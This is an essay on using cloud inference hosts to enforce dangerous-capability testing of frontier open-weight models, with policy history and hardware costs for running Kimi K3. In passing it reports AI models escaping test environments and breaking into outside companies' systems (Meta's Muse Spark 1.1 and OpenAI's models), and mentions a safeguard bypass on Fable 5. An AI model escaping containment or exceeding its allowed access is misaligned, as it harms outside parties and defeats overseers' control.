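# Cloud inference providers as an enforcement point for testing rules on frontier-scale open-weight AI models

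## Why testing rules do not reach published weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The largest open-weight models now rank near the top in capability, and some policymakers want models at that level to face a testing requirement, meaning that someone must assess them for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before the developer releases them. Such a requirement works only if someone can withhold a model that fails, which is impossible once the weights are public. One response is to put the duty on the companies that run open models for paying customers, since the largest models need data-centre hardware and many users reach them only through such companies.

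### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A frontier-scale open model in 2026 has roughly a trillion or more weights.

Training is the search for good values of θ. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers and which requests it refuses. Inference is the use of the trained model. θ stays fixed while a computer reads the user's text, calculates the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.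 A developer trains a model once, at great expense, while inference happens every time someone uses it.

A developer publishes a model's weights by putting θ online as a set of files, with enough description of the function for other people's software to run it. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, distinguishes this from open-source software, which usually comes under standard licences that grant broad rights. Open-weight licences are often custom documents, and some limit commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competitor. The developer can sue over a breach of these contractual limits but cannot turn the model off, because anyone who holds the files can compute the same probabilities without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, keeps θ on servers that it or its chosen partners control, and sells only the model's replies.

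### From the developer to the user

Suppose a clerk at an American insurance company uses a document-review application to summarize a contract, and the application runs on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Moonshot trained the model, decided what it should refuse, wrote the licence and released the files, and its involvement ended there. Download sites, the best known of which is Hugging Face, store such files and let anyone download them. A site can take down a listing, but that doesn't affect the copies people already have.

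A host is a company that runs models on its own or rented hardware and sells access to them. One host has downloaded Kimi K3 and loaded it onto GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of inference. If the host does not own its GPUs, it rents them from a GPU rental firm, which supplies bare machines on which the customer installs everything. The rental firm can cut off a customer, but it does not need to know which model the customer is running.

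When the clerk presses the button, the application adds its own instructions to the contract and sends both to a router. The router passes each request to one of several hosts, often the cheapest or fastest at that moment, and does not run a model itself. The host runs the model on its machines and sends the summary back through the router and the application to the clerk. Moonshot never receives the contract or any information about the clerk.

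The application's maker decides who may use it and what it uses the model for, and the router's operator decides which hosts and models to offer. The host has most of the practical control because it chooses the model, can log or filter what passes through, and can withdraw the model from every customer at once. The insurer could instead self-host, which means running the model on hardware that it owns or rents and controls. Cooley points out that the insurer would then have to handle access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against harmful output itself, whereas a host might have supplied some of them.

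### What a test can stop

Test results can change what happens to a closed model because the developer still holds the only working copies. Testers get access before launch, try the model on tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, and report what they find. The developer can then release the model, add safeguards, open it to a few trusted customers first, or shelve it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main American body for this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing voluntary agreements with CAISI. These agreements allow evaluation before and after release, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026).

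A government can also restrict a closed model after launch. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, and that single order to one company stopped access worldwide. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way describes this in *Check Before Launch* (2026) as a case of bad process: another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

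Such an order could not have switched off Kimi K3. A government might persuade or compel Moonshot to close its own paid service, but every downloaded copy would keep working. A failed test can hold back an open-weight model only before publication, and whether it does depends on the developer. A large American company with offices, staff and government contracts has reasons to cooperate. A foreign developer may have none, and an anonymous one leaves the regulator with nobody to contact. A clean result for the original model is also weak evidence about its derivatives, the models that other people make from it by further training, compression or merging, because those changes can remove the safeguards.

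Open weights are easier to test, but publishing them removes the ability to act on the result. CAISI needs Anthropic's permission to examine an unreleased Claude model, while it can download a published model like anyone else and test it for as long as it likes.

### The federal review of August 2026

The Trump administration's attempt at a review system does not cover open weights. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which the president signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted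 partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than CAISI, decides which models this system covers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, has only a consultative role, and CAISI's own agreements with developers are separate. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check on errors. The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of a model's "development, publication, release, or distribution". A compulsory test for developers or hosts would need another legal basis.

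The order does not mention open weights. The framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August, introduced the exclusion. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The same people said that a clause explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The White House did not publish the text, so the public account depends on what people briefed on it told reporters.

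Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion in part to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. His article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under a definition limited to closed models, that business decision alone would exempt the newer model from the review, even though mistakes are harder to undo once weights are published.

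The exclusion may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials had told the industry they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability (*White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). It is hard to establish from outside whether it did so, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September the administration announced an accord with industry, and the president signed another order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles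 (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

Inclusion in the framework would matter for Meta or Nvidia, but probably very little for Moonshot, because the framework cannot compel developers to cooperate. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Qwen is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

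### Proposals to make testing mandatory

Two linked proposals in Congress would replace some of this voluntary cooperation with legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft would give CAISI a statutory basis. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to publish how they assess and manage risk, and hire a licensed private auditor, called an "independent verification organization", that reports to CAISI. On openness, section 321 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) orders a report on "model weight, data center, and open source security" but imposes no restrictions.

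The same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as a narrower bill drawn from that framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. The definition does not depend on how the developer releases the model, so it covers open-weight models too. However, the bill's duties apply only to developers above a certain size. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it spent $1 billion or more on developing AI and took in revenue above $50 million. For "very large" developers, the figures are $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue.

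Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to cover the cybersecurity of model weights, according to the sponsors' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but this duty means little for weights that the developer intends to give away. The private auditors would also assess very large developers on a continuing basis. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, likes that auditors would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, with no detailed technical standard fixed in law. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the model suspended or restricted.

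"Mandatory testing" is too strong a term for either proposal because, as Sexton observes, neither requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The emergency order is the strongest power in the bill, but it has the same weakness as the Fable 5 directive once the weights are public. An order served on the developer could stop further training and close the developer's own service, but downloaded copies would keep running. A company that only hosts someone else's model did not train it and, on an ordinary reading, is not its developer.

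Sexton's own plan goes further. It would require vetting for any laboratory that releases a frontier model in the United States and bar the release of any model that fails. He makes no separate provision for open weights. He writes that decisions to block or release should be time-bound and as reversible as possible, but with open weights a government can reverse only a decision to block publication.

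Only MacCarthy addresses open weights directly. He asks Congress to include them by name in a mandatory programme, and accepts that this requires a ban on models that fail. To enforce the ban, he looks beyond the developer to download sites and the cloud firms whose servers run the models. Whether that would work is disputed. There is at least some precedent within the administration for regulating through hosts. Axios reported that in 2025 it considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for resulting breaches.

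That draft order concerned security breaches and Chinese models, whereas a testing rule would have to cover dangerous capabilities in models from any country. But the order moved the duty from a developer that American law can hardly reach to a company that needs American customers, data centres and bank accounts. If nobody can hold the weights back, can a government require a test before companies offer to run them as a service?

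## The argument for regulating hosts, premise by premise

A chokepoint is a point that most of an activity must pass through and where someone can stop it. Heavy use of a point is not enough if people can easily go around it, and a company there can only stop activity it recognises. For a legal duty to work, the company must also be within the government's reach.

Whether hosts fit this definition depends on which activity lawmakers want to control. Hosts have no control over possession of the weights. They have a good deal of control over ordinary commercial use by companies like the insurer in the earlier example, which want a cheap and capable model and will settle for a different one if the law makes their first choice unavailable. The main dispute is over how much control hosts have over use by a determined attacker, who wants a particular model for its capabilities and will accept cost,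 delay and legal risk to use it.

### Which companies can stop what

Hosts sell two kinds of access. With a managed endpoint, the host chooses a model, loads it and lists it in a catalogue. With a dedicated endpoint, the customer chooses or uploads the model and the host supplies the capacity to run it.

| Company | What it can stop | Does it know which model is involved? | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
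| Download site | New downloads from that site | Usually, from the listing and the files | Existing copies, other sites, direct file sharing |
| GPU rental firm | A customer's use of its machines | Normally not | Another rental firm, or buying hardware |
| Host, managed endpoint | All use of the model through that host | Yes, because it loaded the model | Another host, GPU rental, self-hosting |
| Host, dedicated endpoint | One customer's use of the model | Only if it inspects what the customer uploaded | Another host, GPU rental, self-hosting |
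| Router | Requests that pass through it | Yes, by catalogue name | Going to a host directly |
| Application | A user, or a kind of use | Usually, by the name its supplier gives | Another application, or a host directly |

Only the download site affects who has the model weights. Routers and applications are easy to bypass, so regulating them adds little where the hosts behind them are already regulated. It would help where an American router sends requests to foreign hosts, since the router may then be the only company in the chain that American law can reach.

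For commercial use, the managed endpoint comes closest to a chokepoint, and Moonshot itself relies on this in its licence for Kimi K3. Anyone may download the model, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that a company selling models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

Long before AI, lawyers faced a similar problem with frauds that an accountant or a lawyer could have stopped by refusing to help. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He set four conditions for imposing it, which Jonathan Zittrain later applied to internet companies in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006).

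The argument requires serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. With open models, the wrongdoer could be the developer who publishes a dangerous model or the user who does harm with it. American penalties can hurt a Chinese developer. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that steal intellectual property by copying American models. But sanctions do not retrieve published weights, and the user may be anonymous or abroad. The requirement is therefore met if the model is dangerous. It fits less well when nobody has tested the model, because the law would then have to treat the missing test as the misconduct.

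A duty is unnecessary if gatekeepers already have good enough reasons to act, but hosts do not seem to have them. According to the same Just Security article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer. The article nevertheless predicts that business customers and their auditors will push cloud providers towards testing standards. That is plausible for flaws that hurt the customer, such as a model obeying instructions hidden in a document. But an insurer that uses a model has much less reason to pay for assurance that the model would refuse to help a stranger make a virus.

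Hosts do worst on Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers reliably prevent the misconduct, regardless of what wrongdoers prefer and what alternatives the market offers them. If one host refuses a customer, the customer can try a foreign host, rent GPUs or buy them. Zittrain describes how courts could shut down the central services on which early file-sharing depended, but later peer-to-peer software let users exchange files with no company in the middle. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the software company Grokster had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Self-hosting a model similarly removes the host, but it requires more hardware than the home computer that was enough for file-sharing.

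The remaining condition is that the law can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who watch over a client through a long and close relationship. A host acts as a bouncer when it checks its catalogue against a list of models, which costs little. If it has to judge from millions of prompts whether someone is planning an attack, it acts as a chaperone, but one that knows its client less well than an accountant does.

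A duty can also lead gatekeepers to monitor less. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because Prodigy screened its message boards, whereas an earlier court had excused CompuServe as a passive distributor. Zittrain recounts that the Prodigy court acknowledged the company might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress later overrode the decision, but a rule that bound only managed endpoints would let hosts avoid the duty in the same way. They could drop the catalogue, let customers upload the models, and no longer know which models they were running.

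Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) criticizes this tradition for looking for misconduct among the people at the gate and neglecting their rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. Most people at a host's gate are like the insurance clerk. A bouncer's duty could take away a tool that they use lawfully, and a chaperone's duty would also mean that someone reads their prompts.

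### Earlier proposals, written for training

The nearest precedents concern compute providers, which supply the computing power others use to train and run AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a scheme borrowed from banking. Once a customer's total computing operations passed a threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity and ultimate ownership, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and a customer who wants that much computing power usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about the order in advance. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall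 either far below the threshold or well above it.

Banking is also a cautionary example. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, and few banks complied before then. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the idea into four roles for compute providers:

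- A securer protects models and data from theft and attack.
- A record keeper stores information about customers and their usage, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- A verifier checks who customers are and whether their use of the machines matches what they have declared.
- An enforcer restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

One of their examples of enforcement is a provider refusing to deploy an unlicensed model, which is very close to a duty on hosts. But both papers are mainly about training. Egan and Heim exclude inference from their scope. Heim and colleagues discuss it, but their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer pre-configured models, such as managed endpoints. They add that the four roles could still help if a government wanted to regulate such services.

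Size is a much weaker filter for inference than for training. A frontier training run in 2024 used tens of thousands of linked chips, and Heim and colleagues estimated that splitting a next-generation run to stay under a legal threshold would require more than ten providers. Inference is easy to split because each copy of a model works alone, so an attacker can run a single copy and look like any other small customer.

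To enforce a testing rule, the provider must also know which model a customer is running. It can probably tell large-scale training from inference by power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Heim and colleagues cite software that reached 95% accuracy in sorting AI workloads by model architecture, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator. They also judged that a provider could not enforce rules on particular models without looking at the customer's code or data.

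That limit applies to GPU rental and largely to dedicated endpoints, but not to managed endpoints, where the host loads the model itself. So refusing to serve a model that failed testing is easiest for the services that Heim and colleagues left out, and hardest for the GPU rental firms they had in mind. The securer's role matters much less here, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. Record keeping remains useful because a host's logs could help police trace a customer after an attack.

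### The argument in six premises

Suppose that a reliable test exists and that an open model of frontier scale has failed it. The case for a duty on hosts then runs as follows:

1. Few users can run the largest open models themselves.
2. Most use of those models passes through hosts that a state can reach.
3. Lawmakers can write a workable duty for those hosts.
4. Hosts can tell which models they are serving.
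5. The use that stays outside the duty is small or harmless enough.
6. The costs are acceptable.

If all six premises hold, a state can keep a model that failed testing away from most users. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because people who cannot run a model on their own machines can still rent machines or use a host abroad.

A little arithmetic shows how weaknesses in the premises combine. Let *s* be the share of a model's use that passes through hosts under the duty, *d* the share of that use that the hosts correctly identify and block, and *r* the share of blocked use that moves elsewhere. The duty then removes

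*s* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

of all use. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, the result is 54%. Determined attackers are much more likely to move than ordinary companies, and if *r* is 0.9 for them, the duty stops only about 7% of their use. The formula counts use and ignores how harmful each use is. If most of the danger comes from a few attackers, a duty could remove half of a model's use and very little of its danger. On the other hand, moving takes money, time and skill, so *r* depends partly on how hard a government makes the alternatives.

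### The dispute over costs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the testing requirement on which the whole argument depends. In a post of 27 July 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category, and asked for "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He worries that attacks may develop faster than defences. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists two further requests: tighter controls on chip exports to authoritarian governments, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Those two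 measures would slow a foreign developer before it had a model to publish, whereas a duty on hosts would take effect after the model was published.

Amodei was answering an industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter began with 25 signatories and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They argued that open models save customers from depending on a single supplier and give defenders the same class of tools that attackers already have. They added that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

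The signatories mainly dispute premise 6, that the costs are acceptable. Their warning that innovation will move overseas also bears on premise 5, because customers who follow it abroad would be outside the duty. Many signatories have a financial interest. Nvidia sells the hardware for self-hosting, as ComplexDiscovery points out, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell hosted models and would have to carry out the duty. But their word "premature" does not rule out later restrictions, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes another industry appeal that accepted "proportionate safeguards".

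David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objects to the agency that would do the testing. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expects long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. The Just Security article on regulating Chinese models notes that China does screen models before their public launch, but for compliance with its information controls. With open weights, foreign hosts could sell access to a model while American hosts waited for the test result.

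Other critics would rather divide the work among many actors than look for a single chokepoint. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists what each could do: developers can clean their training data; application makers can filter prompts and watch for abuse; banks can block payments; security firms can fix vulnerabilities; and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic biology services can control dangerous materials. Similarly, the July 2024 *Recommendations* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, state that the most effective risk reduction will often happen downstream of the weights, though they retain the option of ordering platforms not to offer restricted models.

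People who take this view also reject premise 6, because they think the evidence of danger is too weak to justify restricting a general-purpose technology. The AI Frontiers article relies partly on an August 2025 judgement that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement is hard to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The case for sharing responsibility does not depend on it, and leaves room for some duties on hosts, because a host that filtered prompts and monitored use would be one of the downstream actors. The article also accepts that a government could require outside evaluation of frontier models before release.

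### The dispute over who would be stopped

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, objects to premise 5. He says that once a developer publishes weights, people around the world share them within minutes, so an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", and bad actors abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy, who quotes this objection, thinks attackers would not necessarily find it easy. They would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach those services. He argues that models that failed testing would circulate underground and ordinary companies would avoid them.

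Peng is right about possession. MacCarthy's point about download sites holds only until someone posts the files elsewhere. His point about servers is stronger, because people who have the weights still need machines to run them. He also compares the ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce although some people break them. Copyright is an awkward example, because the Grokster ruling did little to stop file-sharing software.

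The largest gap, as MacCarthy acknowledges, is that the rules would not reach facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction. He proposes cooperating with China, and making access to the American market conditional on safety tests to gain leverage. Heim and colleagues expected the same problem with rules on compute providers, since customers and high-risk projects could move to countries with less oversight. They considered a stricter remedy, in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that joined the scheme, but warned that this could damage the American chip industry.

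Amodei agrees with Peng on a related question. He wrote that banning the use of Chinese models in the United States would not help "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. This is a good objection to a rule on American users, but a weaker one to a rule on American hosts, because a foreign criminal can be a customer of a legitimate American business.

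Peng's objection is also much weaker if the aim is to protect lawful users. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes cloud providers a primary target for testing standards. It focuses largely on American companies that adopt Chinese models with security flaws or political bias, which are the companies Peng says a ban would stop. For attackers, MacCarthy's answer depends on premise 1. If an attacker could run Kimi K3 on a home computer, it would make no difference that American law can reach Amazon and Microsoft.

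## The hardware needed to run the largest open models

An ordinary home computer cannot run Kimi K3 as Moonshot published it. The computer must hold all the weights in memory and read many of them again for every token it produces, so its speed depends on bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. The first premise, that few users can run the largest open models themselves, depends on how hard it is to get around the limits on memory size and bandwidth.

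Kimi K3 is a good test case because it is so large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and those of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The two models' files are the same size, so the memory calculations below apply to both.

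### Why a sparse model still needs all its memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights to produce each token, whereas the simplest kind of language model uses all of them. Most of K3's weights are in blocks called experts, and in each layer a small calculation determines which experts process the current token. Nearly all of K3's 93 layers have 896 experts each and use 16 of them per token, plus two shared experts that process every token. As a result, only about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total, are used for a given token.

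This reduces the arithmetic and the number of weights read for each token, but not the memory needed. The next token may need a different 16 experts, and another user's token may need others, so all 896 have to stay where the processor can reach them quickly. K3 therefore takes up as much memory as any other model with 2.8 trillion weights, though its speed is closer to that of a much smaller one. A host can spread the cost of that memory across thousands of customers, while someone working alone needs just as much and leaves most of it idle.

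### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

K3's 2.8 trillion weights would occupy 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, a common format for trained models. Quantisation reduces this size by storing each weight with fewer bits. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which would occupy 1.4 TB if used throughout. The download is 1.56 TB, mainly because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at 16 bits.

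Those extra 160 gigabytes (GB) make the model too large for a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Such a server has 1,536 GB of GPU memory, which is enough for the estimated size but about 25 GB too little for the actual files, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). NVIDIA's newer B300 has 288 GB per GPU, so eight of them can hold the model. AMD's MI355X has the same capacity, and AMD (2026) ran K3 on a single server with eight of them.

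| GPUs | Combined memory | Do the 1,561 GB of files fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | No |
| 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs | about 2,300 GB | Yes, in one server |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes, across two servers |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | Yes, across two servers |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Yes, across four servers |

vLLM is open-source software for running models on servers. Its developers write in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that K3 "can barely fit" in one B300 server, although the table shows more than 700 GB to spare. Users' conversations need that space. A model keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that it does not have to compute them again, and this store grows as the conversation does. By AMD's estimate, one conversation at K3's maximum length of a million tokens adds about 14 GB to each of the eight GPUs. After loading the weights, the server has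 room for about six such conversations, and fewer once the software has taken its share.

The older H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Twenty of them would have enough in total, but the software must also be able to divide the model evenly. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a method that splits every layer across all the GPUs, so the number of GPUs must divide both K3's 96 attention heads (the units that relate each token to earlier ones) and its internal width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, and the next largest, 16, is too few H100s to hold the weights. Hyperstack therefore used 32, and had K3 answering questions the day after its release.

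Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). According to Hyperstack, Moonshot's reason is that inference becomes more efficient when more chips share one very fast network. K3's experts sit on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel to the right ones and back in nearly every layer. With more chips, each holds fewer experts and has more memory left for conversations. CoreWeave, a cloud company renting out capacity for K3, likewise says the difficulty is serving more requests at once without slowing each user down. It tested 16 GPUs of two kinds. At 32 simultaneous users, the GB200s were too slow for interactive work, while the GB300s, which have more memory, were still gaining throughput.

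The recommended hardware is therefore what a good commercial service needs. A single user can manage with an eighth of it, and that smaller amount is the relevant one for a rule aimed at attackers.

### The speed limit for one user

If every active weight took 4 bits, K3 would read 104 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 52 GB, for each token. Dividing bandwidth by this figure gives an upper limit on speed:

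tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Each MI355X can read 8 TB per second, so eight of them read 64 TB per second and could produce at most about 1,230 tokens per second for one user. The main memory of a desktop PC delivers about 0.1 TB per second, which would allow two tokens per second if the PC could hold the model.

Both limits are too high, because K3 makes the most use of the parts that Moonshot left at 16 bits. According to AMD's list of part sizes, the 896 experts per layer take up 1,446 GB in total. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, or about 26 GB. The rest of the model comes to about 114 GB, and every token uses nearly all of it. K3 as published therefore reads roughly 140 GB per token, which lowers the limits to about 460 tokens per second for the server and 0.7 for the desktop PC.

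Measured speeds are lower still. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of NVIDIA hardware, got 101 tokens per second for a single user on eight B300s, which have about the same bandwidth as the MI355Xs. vLLM's developers reached 118 on 16 GB300s. Reading the weights accounts for only about a quarter of the time in Openzeka's test. The chips also have to exchange partial results in every layer and start thousands of small calculations, and faster memory doesn't remove these delays.

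Speculative decoding can speed up generation. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, so each pass can yield several tokens. vLLM's developers used it to raise their speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. It works best on predictable text, yielding about 4.7 tokens per pass for code and 2.6 for creative writing. On a busy server, it reduces total output. With 64 simultaneous users, Openzeka's total output fell from 1,759 tokens per second to 717 when it turned the technique on.

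Hyperstack's 32 H100s have roughly as much combined bandwidth as eight B300s, yet they produced only 5.8 tokens per second for one user. H100s cannot do arithmetic directly on 4-bit weights and must convert them first. Hyperstack had also connected its four servers by ordinary Ethernet, which is much slower than the links inside a B300 server. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported getting 16.8 tokens per second from 16 H200s in two servers. Someone with enough older GPUs can run K3, but may get a small fraction of a host's speed.

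For comparison, Openzeka treats 15 tokens per second as people's reading speed. But K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a user waits for many tokens that are not part of the reply. When Hyperstack asked its cluster how three friends should split a bill, the answer took 34 to 57 seconds, depending on how much reasoning Hyperstack allowed.

### Why shared use costs less

When 64 people use a server at the same time, it can compute the next token for all of them in one pass. This is called batching. In a model without experts, one reading of the weights would serve everyone. K3 gains less because different people's tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, 64 tokens would together use the following share of the experts in a layer:

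1 − (1 − 16/896)^64 ≈ 68%

The server would then read about 1.1 TB to produce 64 tokens, or 17 GB per token. Serving a single user requires reading 140 GB per token, about eight times as much.

In practice the gain was larger. Openzeka's server went from 101 tokens per second for one user to 1,759 for 64 users, more than 17 times as many, because the users also share the fixed delays. Each of them still got about 27 tokens per second. On 12 November 2026, Spheron was renting out eight B300s for $53.92 an hour. At that price, the cost of a million output tokens is:

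- **One user:** $53.92 ÷ (101 × 3,600 seconds) × 1 million = about $148
- **64 users:** $53.92 ÷ (1,759 × 3,600 seconds) × 1 million = about $8.50

Spheron's own test of K3.1 Pro on the same kind of server, also with 64 simultaneous requests, produced a figure of $6.65. On Hyperstack's 32 H100s, which together cost $64 an hour, a single user would pay about $3,000 per million tokens.

These figures depend heavily on the workload. Openzeka used prompts and replies of only 128 tokens each. The cloud firm Lambda tested prompts of 8,192 tokens on 16 B200s and got 298 output tokens per second across 32 requests. At Spheron's rate of $83.52 an hour for that hardware, a million output tokens would cost about $78.

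SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a far lower estimate of $0.10 per million tokens, but it counts input tokens as well as output and assumes that a very large cloud company pays $2.26 per GPU-hour, a third of Spheron's price. The test also replays coding sessions in which the server has already stored most of each request, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* explains. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to a large host's costs on repetitive work, but it is not comparable with the $148 figure.

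An organization with enough users can get the savings from batching without using a host. Openzeka estimates from its measurements that one B300 server could support about 427 people who each pause for 45 seconds between requests. Renting such a server for a year at Spheron's November price would cost about $470,000. An insurer with several hundred regular users might pay that to keep its contracts on machines it controls. A small firm, or a clerk who summarizes a few documents a day, would save a great deal by using a host.

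Renting hardware by the hour lowers the barrier further. Hyperstack set up a working copy of K3 from scratch in about 52 minutes for about $55, with most of the time and money going to the download. Four more hours of use would bring the bill to about $310. The cost per token is very high, but the total matters more to an attacker who wants only a few answers.

### What owners of smaller machines achieve

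Some people do run K3 at home. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, built around the GB10 chip. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, an owner describes running the complete model at home on 16 of them. Another participant thinks two ordinary American household circuits could power the cluster.

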